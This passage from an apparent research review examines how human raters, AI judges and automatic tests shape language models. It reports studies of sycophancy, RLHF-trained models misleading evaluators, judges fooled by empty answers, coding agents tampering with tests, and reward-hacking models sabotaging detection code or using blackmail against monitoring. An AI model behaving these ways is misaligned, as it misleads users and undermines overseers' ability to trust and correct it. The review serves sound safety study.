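Two other papers from 2026 lean towards sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but reduced its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, even as the model's first-attempt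 accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training changed how the model chooses its final answer but not how it internally represents reasoning errors. However, their model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. That is about three more problems out of 128, so it may be noise. They also began at step 200 of the training and studied only school arithmetic, which the model could nearly always solve in 256 attempts, so it had little room to gain new abilities there.

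Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that in GRPO, a problem on which every attempt fails has no effect on the rewards-based part of training, so the model can't learn from the problems that would teach it most. They therefore gave each model a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. They chose 20 problems in each of three rounds.

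Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the base model. Adding the worked solutions, a small amount of outside help, raised it by 9.8 points. This help came from a teacher, as in distillation, and the teacher didn't need to be human. But a frontier model may have no stronger teacher, and human experts would be an obvious substitute.

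According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of this research, the effect probably depends on the problem. Training makes a model better at choosing among solutions to problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This fits most of the results. It also means that the base model, and the human text it was trained on, still largely determine where that limit is at the start. The most important question for Silver and Sutton's claim is whether repeated training can keep extending the limit, and experiments on small models with a few thousand training steps can't settle it.

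### Systems that write their own tasks

Most models trained with verifiable rewards still practise on problems that people chose. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes this contribution by having one language model both propose and solve programming puzzles. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether a puzzle is valid and what the right answer is.

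Training also rewards the model for proposing puzzles that are difficult but possible for it to solve. It gets no reward for a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its average success rate, so a puzzle it solves in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75 and one it solves in 7 earns 0.125. The developers reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did slightly better on average than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. "Zero" refers only to these problems, since the model had already learned from human text and code.

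R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also works without running code. One copy of a model writes maths questions, and another answers each question several times. The most common answer is treated as correct for training. This improved several small models, but as the questions got harder, the researchers estimated that the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

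A majority vote helps only when the model's most common answer is right. If 40% of its answers are correct and the wrong ones are scattered, training on the vote makes the model more accurate. If 30% are correct and 45% share the same mistake, training reinforces the mistake. The reward rises in both cases because it measures agreement among the answers.

This kind of training can fail completely if it continues for long enough. In "Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?" (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. At first it improved about as much as a model trained on correct answers. Later its performance collapsed because it learned to give the same answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement. This is reward hacking, and the model's own reward did not reveal it. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but knowing when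 to stop requires correct answers to check the model against.

Absolute Zero is less exposed to this problem because it checks answers by running code, which isn't affected by the model's mistakes. If the model predicts that a program prints 7 when it prints 8, running the program will reveal the error. The system could still drift towards puzzles that teach little of value outside programming, since running code can verify an answer but can't measure whether the puzzle was useful.

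### When human data can be dropped

In these cases, the best predictor of whether a system improves without human data is whether its results can be checked independently. The rules of Go, Lean's proof checker and running a program all provide such a check. Human data may still help in these tasks, but the check can expose errors in it. Where no independent check exists, a system that stops learning from people can learn only from its own judgments and may reinforce its mistakes, as can happen with majority voting.

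To learn without human data, a system needs a reliable check on its results and must sometimes succeed. Go meets the second condition because even a game between two beginners has a winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. StarCraft games also have winners, but a random player is unlikely to find the strategies that matter. In mathematics, random symbols almost never form a proof. For tasks like StarCraft and mathematics, human examples are most valuable at the start of training, before the system can earn rewards by itself.

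The system also has to be able to practice safely and a great many times. The later version of AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games, but nobody could test medical treatments on that scale, even though patients' recoveries would provide an independent check on whether the treatments worked.

Finally, success must not depend on conventions that the system can learn only from people. The two versions of Diplomacy differ on this condition, and it also helps explain why R1-Zero was good at mathematics but poor at writing.

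| Task | Independent check | Early successes from random play or output | Depends on people's conventions | Result with less human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | No | Better than with human games |
| One-on-one StarCraft II | Yes | Few useful ones | Little | Much weaker in DeepMind's test |
| Seven-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incompatible with human-like play |
| Overcooked with people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poor with self-play alone, good with varied partners |
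| Maths with a language model | Yes | Only after learning from text | Little | Strong without demonstrations |
| Writing and conversation | No | Only after learning from text | Yes | Weak in R1-Zero |

More computing power could weaken some of these obstacles by letting a system practice more in simulation and make more attempts at a first success. Systems trained without human data may therefore one day outperform those trained with it in StarCraft and formal mathematics, as they have in Go. That would support Sutton's expectation that human knowledge helps only for a while.

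Computing power helps less with learning human conventions. Strouse and colleagues could train a system to cooperate with people in the game Overcooked without human data because there are only so many ways to share a small kitchen, and simulated partners could cover enough of them. There are far too many possible languages, customs and ideas of good writing for simulated partners to arrive at ours by chance. A system can learn ours from existing text, from ratings or by talking to us after its release, but all of these are human data.

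## Whose errors the system learns: people, AI judges and automatic tests

A system trained on human ratings can learn what people consider good writing, but it also learns the raters' mistakes. AI judges and automatic tests make mistakes too, so a developer who replaces human raters with them exchanges one set of errors for another. A grader's error rate often matters less than whether its errors tend to be in the same direction.

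### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A tired rater who clicks the wrong button is as likely to help one answer as the other. This is random error. Systematic error leans one way, as when most raters mistake confidence for knowledge. If b is the lean that all labels share and σ² is the variance of the random error in one label, the average of n independent labels has an expected squared error of

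b² + σ²/n

More labels shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first unchanged.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a flattering wrong one and prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. The flattering answer has a 63% chance of winning a majority after 11 comparisons, 84% after 101 and 99.9% after 1,001. If distracted raters instead chose the correct answer 55% of the time, 1,001 comparisons would have a 99.9% chance of identifying it. A developer can therefore make up for unreliable raters by collecting more comparisons, but only if the raters choose the correct answer more than half the time.

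RLHF's formula for comparisons converts a 55% preference into a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of this estimate is also about 0.20, so the reward model could easily end up neutral. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.02, and the reward model will almost certainly score flattery higher.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the raters' slight preference for flattery, and the finished model can end up giving the flattering answer almost every time. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the exact solution to the RLHF objective raises the flattering one's probability to 88% when the penalty β is 0.1, and to 98% when β is 0.05.

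### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

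To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe the answers in 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. They then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6%, so the lean in the 55% illustration is realistic.

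In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues note that more feedback would improve the reward model if people preferred the truth, but it isn't clear that non-experts do on difficult questions.

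Such studies can mistake agreement with a user who is right for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader on three sets of human comparisons to judge both how agreeable an answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
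|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena, from users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, but raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often. Human raters' preference for flattery therefore depends on who they are, which examples they see and what the developer asks them to judge.

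Raters don't account for all the sycophancy in finished models either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. After learning from demonstrations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average.

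This doesn't fully rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. Other language models that had learned from preferences wrote many of the demonstrations, so some of the raters' influence may have arrived indirectly. AI judges also made many of the comparisons used to train one of the three models, Tülu 3, which makes the result weak evidence about people. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal activity. Even so, training on this data added little to the models' existing sycophancy.

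### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term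 feedback".

Silver and Sutton list "likes" among their grounded rewards. The episode suggests that replacing raters with users doesn't remove the bias if users rate an answer before they learn whether it was good for them. A person who quits her job on a chatbot's advice may give the advice a thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later.

Before the release, the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. People were a likely source of the model's sycophancy, but they were also the first to suspect a problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' positive reaction. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made it more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers'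 concerns block a release even when the test and trial results look good.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Raters can also make mistakes because an answer's faults are well hidden. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more common. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a solution to a programming problem. For the passage questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

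| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, for its wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

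These numbers may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They didn't repeat the others, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. The programming experiment also used an automatic check as its reward instead of human feedback. The check gave a reward of 1 if the answer passed the two simplest tests, a rule Wen and colleagues chose because it resembled how people evaluate programs.

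*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but on a test set called Marketplace it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, which means choosing true statements to give a false impression. The way training on approval works gives good reason to think it can reward persuasion, but how much it does so in practice remains uncertain. The most-cited experiment can't settle that question until someone repeats all of its parts.

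### Which people do the rating

Some errors come from the choice of raters. Suppose 80% of a company's raters belong to a group that prefers direct answers 70% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers them 20% of the time. Overall, the raters prefer direct answers 60% of the time. If the product's users are split evenly between the two groups, they prefer direct answers only 45% of the time, so the reward model gives higher scores to the style users like less. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would reproduce the error.

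Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model differences between raters, which gives each one a reliability k:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · (r(A) − r(B)))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater with reliability k = 2 chooses A 88% of the time and one with k = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. Estimating k for each rater helps when some are careless. But this method assumes that everyone agrees about what is better, so it would treat a careful minority with different values as unreliable. Liu and colleagues think statisticians first have to decide whether they are estimating the average preference, each group's preference or each individual's, a choice that more data can't settle.

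"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to nearly 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and wealthier people than models trained only on text did. One OpenAI model expressed over 99% approval of President Biden, though the public was divided. The study didn't trace these opinions to particular raters, and the companies' instructions or choice of demonstrations could also have caused them.

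In the PRISM project, Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of language models changed with who rated them. A broader group of raters can correct errors that come from leaving people out, but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as trusting an invented statistic when there is no time to check it.

### What AI judges get wrong

Several known biases in AI judges have nothing to do with what an answer says. In "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed judges the same two answers in both orders, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Length also affects verdicts. Dubois and colleagues reported in "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" (2024) that one model's win rate rose from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked it to be verbose.

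Developers can deal with order bias by randomising the order of the answers. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, each answer then benefits half the time, so the systematic error becomes a random one that averages out with more labels. Length bias is harder to remove because changing the order doesn't change an answer's length. Dubois and colleagues estimated the effect of length and subtracted it, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but this method works only for a bias that someone has already identified.

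AI judges also tend to prefer their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" that training a model to recognise its own summaries better made it favour them more. This preference can be justified, since a strong model's answer may be the best one, but it is a problem when the judge is prone to the same mistakes it should catch.

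Some AI judges can reward an answer with no content. In "Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks" (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same irrelevant response, designed to confuse the judge, to every question in AlpacaEval and achieved a win rate of 86.5%. "One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge" (2025) reports that judges sometimes accepted a lone colon, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution to a maths problem. GPT-4o accepted the colon in up to 35% of cases. In one training run, a model learned to write only such opening phrases because the judge rewarded them. The researchers largely fixed this by training a judge on 20,000 examples of empty answers.

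Many of these figures come from AI judges that are several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer of the same mistakes. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built in 2026 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 examples. But it may agree with people less often about the outputs of a model trained to maximize its scores.

### Inherited bias, and why more copies don't help

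An AI judge can inherit bias from the human writing it learns from, which contains plenty of flattery, and from the human comparisons developers often train it on. If raters prefer a flattering wrong answer 55% of the time, a judge that predicts them perfectly will give that answer a 55% chance of being preferred. If the developer then records only the judge's more likely choice, the flattering answer wins every time, so the bias is greater than it was with human raters.

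An AI judge's instructions can also introduce errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading rules, then used the rules to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rules that emphasised such a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained with rules that played it down. The researchers had searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows how a well-meant instruction can encourage flattery, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

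Instructions can also reduce bias. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, the model selected less sycophantic responses.

Asking a judge many times doesn't solve the problem, because a majority vote strengthens whichever answer it already favours. Different models help only if they make different mistakes. If any two judges' random errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n judges is

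σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, averaging ten judges reduces the variance by 36% compared with a single judge, and averaging a thousand reduces it by 40%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. Tayal and colleagues report that debates between models with shared biases produce "redundant consensus".

Models from different companies may often make the same mistakes. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. A panel of more accurate AI judges may therefore be less independent than a panel of less accurate ones.

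### What an automatic test leaves out

A program that checks an answer usually returns the same result every time, so it has almost no random error. Its bias comes from what somebody chose to test. Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, but none of the lists in the tests contain repeated numbers. A function that sorts the list from largest to smallest and returns the second entry will pass, even though it returns 9 instead of 4 when given 9, 9 and 4. Rerunning the same tests won't reveal this error, but adding a test where the largest number is repeated would.

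Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how much the choice of tests can matter. When passing the two simplest tests earned the full reward, the model learned to write programs that looked right to evaluators without being right more often. When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test, an average of 34 per problem, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less. Even a faultless test measures only what it covers, and faults in the tests can also mislead a model.

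Training can also change qualities that no test covers. OLMo 3, one of the models in Yang and colleagues' study, went through a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after its training on preferences. During that stage, its rate of agreement with users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a larger increase than training on either demonstrations or preferences had caused. The researchers couldn't trace the reason because the published data for that stage contained no answers to analyse. A program that checks a maths result wouldn't penalise a model for agreeing with someone's politics, so such a change could pass unnoticed.

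Measuring consequences doesn't avoid the problem either. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for changing a listener's beliefs. In games about court cases, the number of claims they invented rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The reward measured whether the listener's beliefs had changed, as intended, but not whether the new beliefs were true.

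### Why random rewards improved some models

Shao and colleagues' "Spurious Rewards" experiments show that a model's score can improve after training even when the reward contained no useful information, though a better score normally suggests otherwise. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, random rewards, rewards given only for answers known to be wrong, and rewards for putting its answer in the required format.

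| Reward | Improvement on a maths test |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Required format only | 13.8 points |

Training seems to have strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing computer code as part of its reasoning. Before training, the model did this in about 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers tended to be correct more often. After training, code appeared in over 90% of answers, even when the rewards were random. Llama and OLMo models lacked such a helpful habit, which may be why they gained so little.

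A random reward should have no effect on average, because it raises the probability of each answer as often as it lowers it. But the algorithm Shao and colleagues used limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A token at 90% would have to pass 100% to reach its limit, so the limit never prevents it from rising. This slightly favours whatever the model already does most often. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, most of the benefit of random rewards disappeared.

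Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in "Reasoning or Memorization?" When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in the same maths test, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It had apparently seen many of the questions before, and any kind of training might have made it more likely to recall the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement.

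A grader can seem accurate because of what the starting model already knows. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge or an automatic test and sees an improvement still doesn't know whether the new grader is accurate. To find out, the developer could train the same model with random rewards for comparison, repeat this with several unrelated starting models, and test them all on questions written after the starting models' training ended. Researchers could apply the same checks to claims about the value of human feedback.

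### Does removing people remove the bias?

| Grader | Typical systematic error | Does more data reduce it? | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Favouring answers that agree with the user or hide their faults well | Not from similar raters under the same conditions; different raters, more time or clearer instructions can help | Experts with more time, or a program that knows the right answer |
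| AI judge | Favouring long answers, its own style or empty phrases, and copying raters' biases | Not from more copies; examples of the error or a judge with different mistakes can help | People who check a sample, or a developer who submits deliberately bad answers |
| Automatic test | Ignoring anything that nobody wrote a check for | Not from running it again; new kinds of test can help | People who read or use the work, or someone who writes tests independently |

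In Go or formal mathematics, removing human judgement can remove its bias, because the rules define success completely. For a general assistant, doing so mostly changes where the bias comes from. After learning only from text, with no demonstrations or ratings, the three models that Yang and colleagues studied agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model. The figure is approximate because some of the answers were malformed. Still, a developer who used no human raters would start with a model that tends to agree with people.

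Human bias is therefore a poor reason to replace people unless the replacement is less biased or has biases that are easier to find and correct. For the same reason, the biases of AI judges are poor evidence for keeping human raters everywhere. The off-switch game suggests trusting whichever decision-maker is wrong less often, but a developer training a system can use both and benefit if they make different mistakes.

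Suppose people approve 40% of flattering wrong answers, and a fact-checking program approves 20%. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to people's, only 8% of these answers get past both. An AI judge trained on the same people's ratings might also approve 20%, but if people approve all of those answers too, 20% get past both. The program and the judge have the same error rate, but the program catches more of the wrong answers that people approve because its mistakes overlap less with theirs.

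## Whether a goal can be specified without people in the loop

A fact-checking program might approve 20% of flattering wrong answers when a developer tests it. That rate will rise if the developer then uses the program to grade a model in training, because the model learns to give the kinds of answers the program overrates. A measure that was accurate in testing can therefore be misleading by the end of training. If this can happen to any measure fixed in advance, something has to keep correcting the goal while the model learns, and the dispute is over whether people have to do it.

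### Why optimisation spoils a good measure

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains how this happens to a reward model.

Part of the problem is noise. If a score equals the true quality of an answer plus a random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. When quality and error follow normal distributions, and scores count from the average,

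expected quality = score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. The developer gains less than the scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer.

The measure does more damage when the policy moves outside the range where the measure was tested. For example, if longer answers are usually more informative, the reward model learns to reward length. Training then produces answers far longer than any the raters saw, and at some point extra length makes them worse while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think this mostly explains why quality can fall rather than just rise more slowly.

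A measure that could never fail in this way would have to be very close to the goal itself. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" measures, which no change of policy can increase while reducing the true reward. Apart from trivial cases, such a measure must rank every policy in the same order as the true reward. Checkmate meets this condition because it is the goal of chess. Most measures don't, so they can fail, but the theorem covers all possible policies, and training may never reach the ones where the measure and the goal disagree.

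### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimised before this happens. Asking people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, optimised policies against those smaller models, and checked the results against the gold scores.

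They measured how far a policy had moved from the starting model as d = √KL, using the same divergence that RLHF usually penalises. Their simplest method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true reward followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the gains wear away. The reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, it develops as follows:

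| Distance d | Gain, ad | Loss, bd² | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

These values are only an illustration. In best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the distance d grows very slowly with n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives about 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. But smaller reward models have a larger b, and the researchers did see the true reward rise and then fall. They had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

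Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

This also rises and falls, but more gradually. The true reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, instead of twice that distance. Reinforcement learning also moves further from the starting model to get the same improvement, so a distance that is dangerous for one method may be safe for the other.

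A developer who wants to stop at the peak can't find it from the reward model's own score. Gao and colleagues could find it because they had the gold model. A developer without one needs people, or some other measure that the training hasn't made unreliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty didn't raise the peak. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

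Gao and colleagues' gold model also simplifies the problem by leaving out any gap between the raters' choices and what people really want. The policies they tested were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in applying the curves to systems that could.

### What later work adds to the curve

Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. With GPT-4's judgments used as the ground truth, the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

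Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards between answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is the smaller, the developer could safely train further. If the other term is the smaller, training further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

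Aouad and colleagues tested how the best true reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The reward closely followed √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, compared with 0.803 for √M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990. If the gain were proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%. They haven't tested this with human preferences or by training a policy, and their theory assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance.

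Comparisons collected during training may be worth more, because they can cover the outputs that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if a developer retrained the reward model k times at equal distances along the way:

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single reward model gives a peak reward of about 1.4 at d = 2.7, and the gain is gone by d = 7.4. With four reward models used in turn, the reward at d = 7.4 would be about 5.1. This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues say it must break down if k, the number of reward models, is large enough.

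*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and retraining never eliminated it. This supports correcting a goal during training, but it doesn't show that people have to supply the corrections, since the gold model supplied all of them.

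### Cheating under human and programmed rewards

Reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, doesn't depend on who or what gives the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers it in training with human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball using human feedback on video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. More ratings from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior. Wen and colleagues' programs misled evaluators in a similar way, because the evaluators could approve only what they could see in the time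 allowed.

The best-known failure of a programmed reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers expected the game's score to reflect success in the race. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the agent kept circling in a lagoon where it could hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

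OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this, which is plausible because anyone watching would have seen that the boat wasn't racing. For some tasks, judging behavior is also easier than writing a reward function for it. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a robot's backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one the robot learned from human comparisons.

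Coding agents now provide many more examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that tamper with their tests, cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is evidence of cheating. Leading models cheated in up to 76% of cases on realistic versions of the tasks.

Other cases are harder to classify. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes agents that had to fix a bug in an old copy of a program. One agent installed a newer release and read its source code, while others downloaded a file that already contained the fix. A programmer at work might do the same to save time. It counts as cheating here because the developers wanted the agents to learn to find the fix themselves, and a test that only runs the repaired code can't detect where the fix came from.

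### When a model learns more than the cheat

The harm from a faulty reward may spread beyond the task. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments where they knew the cheats would work.

As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although the training hadn't rewarded any of this. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts then hid part of the problem, because the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent.

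Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. This is probably because a model learns something about what kind of system it is when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the central result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about two ways to cheat. It learned to cheat almost every time, and its wider misbehaviour increased as it did. One check was whether it would use blackmail to prevent a new monitoring system. Wider misbehaviour did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and models trained in a patched environment behaved better.

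They also tried to prevent the effect by first training models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then said reward hacking was acceptable, even when challenged, but training in the faulty environment still left them more misaligned than before. Their misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Asking a model what it believes is therefore a poor way to check whether its training has gone well.

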